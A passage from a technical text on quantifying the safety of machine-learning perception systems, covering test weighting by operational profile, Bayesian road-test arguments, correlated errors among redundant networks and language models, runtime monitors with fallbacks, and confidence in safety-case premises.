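The operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. A test set with a different mix gives a biased estimate, even if every label is correct. In this invented example, a team has tested its network mostly by day:

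| Condition | Error rate | Share of test images | Share of images in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.5% | 90% | 60% |
| Night | 4% | 10% | 40% |

The test gives an average error rate of 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.85%. In use, the rate is 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 4% = 1.9%, more than twice as high. The team can correct the estimate without new images if it weights the two error rates by their shares in use.

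The mismatch also affects the zero-failure bound. Suppose the network had made no errors on 9,000 day images and 1,000 night images. Applying the formula to all 10,000 images would give an overall bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03%, which is too low. The test can't rule out that the network's errors all occur at night, at a rate of up to 3/1,000. Since 40% of the images in use are night images, the overall error rate could be as high as 0.12%. This is four times the first bound because night images are four times as common in use as in the test.

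Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this weighting into a method for safety assurance. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as every combination of rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night. Each of these eight situations gets its own estimate of the failure probability. The method weights the estimates by how often the situations occur:

overall failure probability = P(s₁) × f(s₁) + … + P(s₈) × f(s₈)

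Here P(s₁) is the share of situation 1 in use and f(s₁) is the probability of failure in that situation. The method also tracks the uncertainty in each value. With two possible outcomes, success and failure, this uncertainty is usually 2/(r + 2) after r observations, which gives 1 with no data, 0.1 after 18 observations and 0.001 after 1,998. If the car assigns a 70% probability to rain during an observation, that observation counts as 0.7 of a trial for rain and 0.3 of a trial for dry weather.

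The data can come from "shadow mode", where a network runs in a moving vehicle without controlling it. Herd and colleagues tried the method on an object detector and report that it revealed situations where the detector performed poorly, as well as gaps in the data, that a single average had hidden. The method assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within each situation and that the car can usually identify which situation it is in. Using more situations makes the first assumption more plausible but leaves less data for each. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 situations, and showing an error rate below 0.1% in every one would take about three million independent trials without a failure.

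### Starting from prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a car before they road-test it, and using that knowledge might reduce the miles they need to drive. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include it, but requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone could justify. Those probabilities strongly affect the result when a test has few or no failures.

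Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. Zhao and colleagues apply it to road tests as follows:

1. The engineers state a limited belief that they can defend, for instance that they are 90% sure the car's rate of fatal failures is at most ε per mile.
2. Among all the prior distributions that fit this statement, a calculation finds the one that gives the least support to the safety claim after the test.
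3. The engineers report the confidence that follows from this worst case.

For a test without failures, the worst case puts the whole favourable belief θ (here 0.9) at ε, and the rest just above the claimed bound p. After n miles, the probability that the true rate is at most p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

The next table shows how many death-free miles are needed for a probability of 95%, where p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a hundredth of p.

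| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

A prior confidence of 50% leaves the distance close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, while 90% reduces it to a quarter of that figure. In the last row, the engineers already have the confidence they wanted before the road test, so all the support for the claim comes from earlier evidence.

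With a prior confidence of 90%, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The larger figure assumes that no vehicle could have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, a limit Zhao and colleagues give as an illustration. After a death, the worst case places the favourable belief at that limit. A car that safe would almost never have had a fatal accident, so the death counts heavily against the belief.

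The 90% also needs support. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, experience with similar systems, and verification of a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning. Experience alone provides limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n earlier projects, an observer who began with no information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier products that each met their own very strict target. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the method as a way to make the testing feasible if confidence in the vehicle is already relatively high.

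### Simulated drives and chosen scenarios

Simulation can supply far more miles than road driving. By 2020, Waymo had driven over 20 million miles and simulated over 10 billion, according to Zhao and colleagues. Simulators can also concentrate on difficult scenes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in one drive in 1,000, and a team simulates 5,000 such drives and sees 50 failures. The failure rate in this scenario is 1%, so the scenario contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or one failure per 100,000 drives. Seeing the same 50 failures in ordinary driving would take about five million drives.

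The estimate depends on two assumptions: that the scenario really occurs once in 1,000 drives, and that the network fails as often on simulated pedestrians as on real ones. Running more simulations can't check either assumption. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software tests in 2011. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was now about the test equipment and the program that decides which outputs are correct. According to Salako and Muhammad, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that scenario tests need a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop, estimating the remaining risk and claiming that a simulation is realistic. Passing every scenario in a catalogue provides no evidence about hazards missing from the catalogue.

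### What fleet records can show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, two with injuries and none fatal. That was too few miles to compare the fleet's injury or death rate with that of human drivers. Driverless taxi services now accumulate miles much faster. A service with 2,500 cars, each driving 110 miles a day, would drive more than 100 million miles in a year.

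Such a record is strong evidence about injuries. A fleet whose true injury rate is 20% below the human rate has an 80% chance of demonstrating it in 161 million miles. If its true rate is half the human rate, the same formula gives about a tenth of that distance. The evidence about deaths is much weaker. In 2024, 39,345 people died on US roads over about 3.3 trillion vehicle miles, or 1.2 per 100 million. If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, its death rate could still be as high as 3 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, two and a half times the human rate. Human drivers would cover the same distance without a death about 30% of the time.

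Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries assumes that the fleet has roughly the same ratio of deaths to injuries as human drivers. The ratio could be higher if the fleet avoids minor collisions but occasionally doesn't detect a pedestrian when driving at high speed.

A taxi fleet in a few cities has a different operational profile from the average American driver, so its record should be compared with that of human drivers on the same roads at similar times. The human figures also omit many events that a fleet's own sensors would record. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official statistics miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. Including the missing events raises the human rates to 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles, which makes a fully recorded fleet compare more favorably.

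Another common measure is the fall in disengagements, occasions when a human driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues consider this trend useful for planning but unsuitable as direct evidence of safety. The number of disengagements also depends partly on how cautious the test drivers are.

A fleet can also gather evidence while limiting the risk. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a manufacturer starts with a small deployment and uses its safe operation to justify a somewhat larger one. The survival formula from 1993 shows why the early steps must be small. After 100 million miles without a death, an observer with no prior belief would put the probability of another 10 million without one at 91%, but of another billion at only 9%.

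### Evidence for a network that has changed

All this evidence applies only to the version of the software that was tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini explain that repairing a conventional program can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. Only another long period without failures would show that the repair had not made the program worse.

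Retraining changes more than a repair does, because it can alter every weight in the network. A retrained pedestrian detector might therefore miss people the old one detected throughout 275 million miles. If a fleet covers 100 million miles a year and its network changes every month, each version drives about 8 million miles. If no one dies in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate is 36 per 100 million miles, about 30 times the human rate.

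A change in the surroundings can have the same effect. A record from streets without electric scooters says little about streets full of them.

Engineers can still use some of the old record, but they need an argument that connects it to the new version. Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to two unknown failure rates, before and after the change, and let engineers state a partial belief about how the two rates are related. If the engineers can justify high confidence that the new version is no worse, much of the old evidence still counts. Replaying recorded drives through the new network can support that belief, but a recording can't show how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted if the new version had steered or braked differently.

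Zhao and colleagues also suggest why a vehicle's failure rate might stay roughly constant while its network changes. A simple safety subsystem without machine learning could catch so many of the network's errors that the remaining risk would hardly depend on the network. They call this only a first approximation, because retraining also changes which errors the subsystem has to catch.

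## Can redundant networks or runtime monitors catch the remaining errors?

Testing can't show that a network almost never makes a dangerous error, so engineers add parts meant to catch errors while the system runs. They can run several networks and compare the outputs, or add a monitor program that checks each output and can reject it.

### Three chips and three networks

Triplicated hardware protects a system against random faults. Three chips run the same calculation, and a voter passes on any result that at least two of them share. If a bit flip changes one result, the voter uses the result from the other two chips. This works because random faults rarely affect two chips in the same way at the same time.

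Triplication doesn't help against an intrinsic error, because all three chips hold the same weights and output the same wrong label.

Outvoting such an error takes three different networks. Suppose each gives a wrong label for 1% of inputs, and networks that are wrong about the same input choose the same wrong label. The vote then fails whenever at least two networks are wrong. If their errors are independent and each has probability p, the chance of this is

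P(vote wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers two wrong networks and the second covers three. With p = 0.01, the result is about 0.03%.

Now suppose that 30% of each network's errors occur on inputs that all three get wrong. The vote fails on these inputs, which make up 0.3% of all inputs. If the networks' other errors are independent, they make the vote fail on only about another 0.015%.

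| Errors of the three networks | Vote wrong | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1% | None |
| Three tenths common to all | 0.31% | 3 times |
| Independent | 0.03% | 34 times |

Adding more networks with the same common errors would reduce the 0.015% but not the 0.3%. The assumed overlap isn't extreme, since in the ImageNet experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50, two copies gave the same wrong answer on at least 8% of the ordinary images, a third of each copy's errors.

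### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem with ordinary programs. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the results. The method's expected reliability depended on the assumption that the programs would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million more and compared its outputs with those of a 28th, heavily tested "gold" program. Unlike a golden run of a neural network, the gold program's output was meant to be correct.

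Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at a confidence level of 99%.

Students from both universities made some of the same mistakes. For example, one task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

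Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from a single application and might not extend to others. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

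In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had found no such ambiguity behind their students' common mistakes.

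Voting still reduced failures about threefold, as in the example with three tenths of the errors in common. In a million tests, a single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit with twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43%. The share fell below 30% when all the programs in a group came from the same model.

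### Separately trained networks

Neural networks of different designs make errors on the same inputs. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues tested two image classifiers, DenseNet121 and InceptionV3, on three collections of photographs (*Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, 2025). After they rejected every output with a confidence score below 0.8, DenseNet was wrong on 5.1% of the images and Inception on 6.5%. Both were wrong on about 4% of the images, compared with the 0.3% expected if their errors were independent.

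The 0.3% is a rough comparison, because the figures are averages over three collections that may differ in difficulty. The researchers also deliberately altered some test images, which could mislead both networks at once. Both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet and then trained on the same photographs. Despite these caveats, most of DenseNet's confident errors occurred on images that Inception also got wrong.

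*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. Improving models may therefore not make their errors more varied.

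In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would be expected to include a right answer on 98.7%. The paper nevertheless takes the 98.4% as a sign that the models collectively "know" the answer.

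Models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models don't share misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three language models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But if two perfect forecasters both give an event a probability of 70% and it doesn't happen, they make identical errors, which arise because the available information didn't settle the outcome. Part of the 0.77 correlation may therefore come from aleatoric uncertainty.

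If three networks all lack the information needed to determine the answer, adding a different kind of sensor is likely to help more than adding a fourth network.

Engineers can measure how often redundant networks fail together when this happens frequently, but a safety claim may require it to be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Suppose two networks each fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent and each affected one hour, both networks would fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Confirming that rate by observation would take 300 million failure-free hours, the same as for a single system with that rate.

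### Rejecting doubtful outputs

Comparing two networks is useful even without a majority, because the system can reject an output when they disagree. In the example where the networks share three tenths of their errors, two networks would disagree on about 1.4% of inputs and be wrong together on about 0.3%. This leaves as many undetected errors as a vote of three, but the system has no answer on about 1.4% of inputs.

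A system that answers only some inputs uses selective prediction. Most such systems have one network and reject outputs whose confidence score, or another estimate of uncertainty, fails a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = answered inputs / all inputs

risk = wrong answers / answered inputs

The risk-coverage curve plots the risk against the coverage at every possible threshold. The table shows four points on such a curve, with invented counts for 1,000 street images.

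| Lowest score accepted | Answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 18 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 700 | 7 | 70% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 400 | 4 | 40% | 1% |

The first 100 rejections remove 32 errors. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 rejects another 300 images but removes only three errors, so the risk stays at 1%. The last four errors have scores as high as the correct answers around them. A perfect selector would reject only the 50 errors, reaching zero risk at 95% coverage.

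### Fail-controlled classifiers

A "fail-controlled classifier" is a classifier with added parts that reject outputs they identify as probably wrong. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2024), introduced the idea, and the 2025 study extended it. Their reasoning is that the rest of a system can prepare for a missing output more easily than for a wrong one. The main designs are:

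- An input check looks for inputs that are damaged or unlike the training data.
- An output check rejects outputs with a low confidence score, for instance below 0.8.
- A safety wrapper combines both checks and may also examine the numbers inside the network.
- A fallback sequence passes a rejected input to a second classifier, then to a third, and gives no answer only if all of them reject it.

The next table gives results from the 2024 study as percentages of all test inputs. Random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees and aren't neural networks, but the same checks work with them.

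| Classifier and task | Check | Wrong before | Wrong after | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, small photographs | Wrapper | 40.8% | 13.9% | 52.4% |
| Random forest, attacks on a computer network | Wrapper | 12.3% | 2.3% | 24.5% |
| XGBoost, air and oil leaks in a machine | Input check | 12.6% | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| XGBoost, same task | Output check | 12.6% | 12.6% | 0.01% |

For AlexNet, an old image classifier, the wrapper reduced wrong answers from 40.8% to 13.9% of all images, but it also reduced correct answers from 59.2% to 33.7%. Of the images that AlexNet still answered, 29% were wrong, compared with 41% before. A user who sees only the accepted answers would therefore notice a much smaller improvement than the overall drop in wrong answers suggests.

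The input check for leaks came close to the ideal, since over 99% of the answers it rejected were wrong. For network attacks, only 41% of the answers the wrapper rejected were wrong.

In 2025, Khokhar and colleagues reported that, averaged over three image collections, DenseNet with an input check rejected 3.2% of the images and was wrong on 18.1%. With an output check, it rejected 32.7% and was wrong on 5.1%. Fallback sequences had a similar trade-off, giving more answers but letting through more errors when the last classifier rarely rejected anything. Voting among several classifiers with checks left the fewest errors overall.

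These figures include errors caused by altered or unfamiliar inputs as well as intrinsic errors. Zoppi and colleagues rotated, recoloured or added noise to 30% of their test images, and their non-image tasks included kinds of attack or failure missing from the training data. A network for unaltered photographs might have fewer errors to catch, and a check designed to spot strange images might catch a smaller share of those errors.

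### What the checks miss

An output check can't catch errors with high confidence scores. In the extreme case in the last row of the table above, XGBoost's confidence scores were so high that the check rejected only one output in 10,000, although one in eight was wrong. Oil leaks were missing from its training data, so it hadn't learned to recognize them. Specifying a lower acceptable error rate doesn't help here, because no practical threshold separates the errors from the correct outputs.

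The input check caught almost all of these errors, but it was itself a classifier trained to sort inputs into known and unknown, so it also depended on its training examples. If the campus robot's team trains both the network and the monitor on images from July, neither has examples of people in snow. The monitor might reject every snowy image, or it might treat a person in a white coat as familiar background.

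A language model that checks another model's answers can miss errors for the same reason. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and another model on 70%, and both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of these cases, the judge accepts wrong answers to 9% of the questions, which is 30% of the other model's errors.

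Too many rejections cause different problems. A car whose camera network rejects a third of all images can't brake every time. Its designers could require ten rejections in a row before it brakes, but at 30 images per second this delays braking by a third of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4.6 metres. Uber's car in Tempe had a one-second delay built in to guard against false alarms.

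Whether a rejection is safe depends on what the system can do next. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a car can tolerate an occasional rejection of a traffic sign if it recognizes the sign soon enough afterwards. A train can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. Even for a car, stopping may be dangerous on a motorway or a level crossing.

### A simple fallback that engineers can verify

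A common reply to these limits is that the safety claim can rest on a simpler fallback instead of the network. The fallback takes over when the network's behaviour becomes dangerous, and engineers can verify it separately. It only needs to bring the system into a safe state, not do the network's whole task.

Knight and Leveson describe two early examples with pairs of programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed too much for too long, the system disconnected, and backup procedures let the crew continue the flight and land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Neither system had to work out which program was right, but both still depended on the programs not making the same mistake.

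A fallback can avoid that dependence by not using the network's output. Suppose the campus robot can stop within one metre, and a small program stops it whenever a laser scanner detects anything less than 1.5 metres ahead. The program doesn't need to recognize pedestrians, so it also stops the robot for a person in a lion costume or one whom the network classifies as a signpost.

The accident rate is then roughly

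rate of dangerous network errors × P(fallback fails, given such an error)

If the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the fallback fails in one in 10,000 of those cases, an accident occurs about once in 10 million hours. Showing this rate directly would take 30 million hours of testing without an accident. Testing the two parts separately would take about 3,000 hours without a dangerous network error and 30,000 trials of the fallback without a failure, with 95% confidence in each result.

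This saving holds only if the 30,000 trials resemble the situations in which the network fails. A person in dark clothes at dusk is hard to see in a camera image and may also reflect little laser light. If the scanner misses one such person in 100, and these are the people the network misses, the accident rate is 100 times higher than calculated. Using a different type of sensor makes such shared failures less likely but doesn't rule them out.

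The fallback must also cover every hazard in the claim. A scanner that points straight ahead won't stop the robot from rolling down a flight of steps. The fallback must act early enough, which is much easier at 6 km/h than at 120 km/h. It must also leave the robot in a state that is safe where it stops, and cause few enough false stops that the operator leaves it on.

Some tasks have no simple fallback. A slow robot can use a distance sensor to trigger a stop, but no comparably simple device can check whether a network has missed a tumour in a scan. A doctor could check the scans that the network rejects as too uncertain, but would not see the ones it got wrong with high confidence.

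The network's error rate matters even with a well-verified fallback. If an update makes the robot's network err ten times as often, the fallback has to act ten times as often, and the expected number of accidents rises tenfold.

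## At which steps does the uncertainty weaken a safety argument?

A fallback protects pedestrians only if other conditions hold, such as having enough time to act. These conditions are premises of the safety argument, and the safety claim follows from them. Uncertainty about the network can undermine each premise in a different way, so each needs its own evidence.

### An argument in five premises

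Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will dangerously miss fewer than one in a million of the pedestrians it meets on city streets by day and at dusk. For a car with working hardware and no attacker, the argument might have these premises:

1. The car can avoid any pedestrian that its network detects at least 40 metres away.
2. The 30,000 pedestrians in the test represent those the car will meet.
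3. The network detected all 30,000 in time, so it misses fewer than one in 10,000, at a 95% confidence level.
4. A fallback catches at least 99% of the misses that could do harm.
5. Premises 1 to 4 remain true after software updates and changes on the streets.

Multiplying 1 in 10,000 by 1 in 100 gives 1 in a million, so the claim follows if all five premises are true. If any of them is false, the others don't support the claim.

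Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, analyse a similar argument. They use "assurance uncertainty" to mean a lack of knowledge about whether an argument is complete and valid. Because of this uncertainty, the failure rate that engineers estimate from samples can differ from the rate on the road. Burton and Herd grade the uncertainty on a scale borrowed from the economist Dow. The examples here apply this scale to the pedestrian detector.

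| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance events in the world | Whether a woman at the kerb will cross |
| 2 | A probability, given the evidence | The true miss rate, after a test of limited size |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether the test includes enough people at dusk |
| 4 | How the world works | Whether the engineers know which conditions matter |

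Engineers can put reliable numbers on the first two levels, but level 4 depends largely on judgement. Burton and Herd require no more than mild uncertainty on each of the four levels, so a narrow confidence interval can't make up for a poor understanding of the street.

### Does the requirement describe the danger?

Premise 1 depends on what the engineers meant by "pedestrian". They may have pictured people walking upright and forgotten a child on a sledge. Burton and Herd call the difference between what people intend and what they specify the "semantic gap". The uncertainty is epistemic, but more test images won't reduce it if the same definition determines which images the team collects.

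Hazard analysis, standard vocabularies for traffic scenes and lists of known difficult conditions can provide evidence for the premise. Burton and Herd also suggest simplifying the requirement, so that the network has to detect every obstacle, human or not. The requirement then covers the child on the sledge without having to define "pedestrian". But the car still has to predict where the child will go, and conditions that nobody has thought of remain a source of doubt.

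### Does the test represent the street?

Epistemic uncertainty about rare situations can weaken Premise 2, and a large test can hide this uncertainty. Herd and colleagues trained the object detector YOLOv12-Large on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 road images. They then sorted the 10,000 validation images by weather and light and counted how many labelled people the network found.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
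|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The estimates include one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so 5 out of 22 becomes 6 out of 24. The overall figure of 65.3% gives almost no information about fog, despite its apparent precision. When the researchers combined the situations while tracking the uncertainty in each, the estimate stayed at 65.3% but its uncertainty was about 21 times as large.

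To test the effect of misidentifying the situation, the researchers moved up to half of the clear-day results into other situations. By their formulas, moving 1% of the clear-day results into the fog group would raise the fog group's estimate from 25% to 51%. They report that such mistakes increase uncertainty, but their formula lowers it from 0.083 to 0.030 because it counts the misplaced results as additional evidence.

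The network missed a third of the labelled people even on clear days, far from the perfect score in premise 3. Many of those it missed may have been distant or mostly hidden, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that they counted such people the same as a fully visible person nearby. A manufacturer could reach a perfect score only by deciding which misses matter, so the argument depends more on the requirement in premise 1.

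### Does the measured error rate hold?

Premise 3 concerns a rate, so it can allow for aleatoric uncertainty. A dark smudge at dusk may remain ambiguous however much the network is trained, but a large enough test measures how often such images lead to a miss. However, the 95% confidence level accounts only for sampling error, and it is valid only if the trials are independent and the labels are correct.

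If the annotators overlooked the same dark figure as the network, the test records no miss. Checking the images against laser-scanner data would expose some of these cases, but not those where the scanner also misses the person. The team also has to repeat the test on the car's own chip, since rounding can change an output when two scores nearly tie. Burton and Herd say a safety argument must examine such differences in numerical precision.

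### Does the fallback catch the misses?

The network and the fallback may miss the same people, which would weaken premise 4. Testing each separately may not reveal this.

Burton and Herd consider a monitor that rejects inputs unlike the training data. To test it, engineers need a definition of "unlike", which depends on the same incomplete description of the street as premise 2. Unfamiliar inputs are also rare, so they suggest adding artificial ones. Even a monitor that recognizes every unfamiliar input may not help much, because the engineers still have to show that such inputs cause the dangerous misses. For example, an ordinary-looking pedestrian whom the network confidently labels "signpost" would pass the monitor.

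### Does the evidence still apply?

Retraining creates new epistemic uncertainty because it changes the network that was tested. The manufacturer can repeat the tests and compare the two versions, but it can't know how the new one will behave in situations the tests didn't cover. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the owner of an AI application may not control when its model changes, and so may be unable to freeze the version that reviewers approved.

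Old evidence can also hide a change in performance. Suppose a network has missed 200 of 20,000 pedestrians, or 1%, and an update raises its miss rate to 5%. After another 1,000 pedestrians, the combined record shows 250 misses in 21,000, or 1.2%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method, which gives old and new observations equal weight. Discarding old results after each update would avoid this problem but leave the manufacturer with much less evidence.

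### A low error rate and confidence in it

The claim of one dangerous miss in a million is about the car, while assurance confidence is how strongly the evidence supports that claim. A manufacturer can have weak evidence for a very low miss rate or strong evidence for a high one.

Suppose reviewers give each of the five premises a 1% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 5%, however the doubts are related. Suppose also that the car would dangerously miss one pedestrian in 10,000 if the argument were unsound. The reviewers' overall probability of a dangerous miss is

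P(miss) = P(sound) × P(miss | sound) + P(unsound) × P(miss | unsound)

With a 5% chance of an unsound argument, this is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or about six per million. The table shows how this rate changes if the manufacturer improves either the claimed rate or the argument.

| Claimed misses per million | Chance that the argument is unsound | Overall misses per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95 |
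| 0.1 | 5% | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.5 |

Making the claimed rate ten times lower hardly changes the overall risk, because most of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. If the argument were ten times less likely to be unsound, the overall risk would fall to a quarter of its original value.

In this example, every car in the fleet has the same rate of dangerous misses, either one or 100 per million encounters, and the reviewers don't know which. No car has a rate of six per million. Experience on the road can help the reviewers find out which rate is right, since a fleet with the higher rate would average three dangerous misses in its first 30,000 encounters.

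### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

The 1% doubts in that calculation were assumed. Subjective logic is one way to derive such numbers from evidence. It represents an opinion about a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r observations for the claim and s against it, they are usually

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

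With no observations, the uncertainty is 1. After nine observations for the claim and nine against it, belief and disbelief are both 0.45 and the uncertainty is 0.10. A single probability would be 0.5 in both cases.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply these formulas to a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then raise the uncertainty because they can't be sure of the quality of the test data.

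This step mixes up the error rate and the confidence in a claim about it. The belief of 0.9558 is almost exactly the share of cones found, but a safety argument has to show that this share is high enough. If we assume no prior knowledge, the same test makes it practically certain that the true share is above 90%. The probability is about 93% that it is above 95%, and less than 0.1% that it is above 97%. How well the test supports the claim therefore depends on the required share, which the opinion doesn't include.

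### Updating the opinion while the car drives

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues update the opinion with a safety performance indicator of the kind that the standard UL 4600 calls for. A frame violates their indicator if the network misses at least half of the cones within a certain distance. For each window of ten frames, the method does the following:

1. Count the frames with and without a violation, and turn the counts into an opinion about the indicator.
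2. Add this evidence to the existing opinion about the claim.
3. If there were violations, move part of the remaining belief to disbelief as a penalty.

Without the penalty, the method would react very slowly. Ten violations in ten frames would lower the belief from 0.9558 only to 0.9519, because the 2,440 earlier observations outweigh them.

The next table follows an invented opinion based on 34 observations for a claim and 4 against it. It assumes that the share of belief moved as a penalty equals the disbelief in the indicator, which is 3/12, or a quarter, for a window with three violations.

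| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before driving | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After ten frames without a violation | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| After ten more with three violations, before the penalty | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| After the penalty | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Bringing the belief back to 0.85 would take nine windows without a violation, which is only three seconds at 30 frames per second. The method assumes that the windows are independent, but three seconds of video may show the same few cones throughout. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues plan to relax this assumption in future work.

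The method was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with YOLOv8 as the detector. Belief fell and disbelief rose in a scenario with violations, while belief rose gradually in one without. A short drive at night provided too little evidence to remove much of the uncertainty. The results are curves for a few scenarios, and the study doesn't check whether a belief of 0.8, for example, corresponds to any particular level of safety. The simulator also provides the position of every cone, whereas a real car would need another source of information to count the cones it missed.

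### Bayesian networks for assurance confidence

A Bayesian network can combine evidence that isn't a count of successes and failures. Each node represents something uncertain, such as whether the test data are complete, and a table gives the probability of each of its possible values for every combination of values of the nodes it depends on.

For an invented example, suppose a claim about a pedestrian detector depends on whether its test data are complete and whether visibility is good. Experts consider the data complete with a probability of 0.8 and fill in this table:

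| | Good visibility | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| **Data complete** | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| **Data incomplete** | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In good visibility, the probability that the claim holds is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90, or about 0.97. When a sensor reports fog, it falls to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.82. If the experts had written 0.20 instead of 0.50 in the last cell, the probability in fog would be 0.76. Experiments could supply some of these values, but teams often have little data on the worst combination.

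Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance build such networks for the detector in their self-parking car. They convert a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can lead to a hazard, into nodes and connections. Separate networks estimate confidence in the training data, the robustness of the model and the adequacy of the tests. Experts provide most of the initial probabilities, which can be refined with later data, and Monte Carlo dropout is used to estimate the model's uncertainty.

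One input is the share of the dataset that shows scenarios relevant to the safety goal. This is a weak measure of completeness, since a dataset of images that all showed the same dangerous crossing would get a perfect score. The article shows that the software can calculate confidence values, but doesn't compare them with how often the detector fails.

### Confidence from a record without failures

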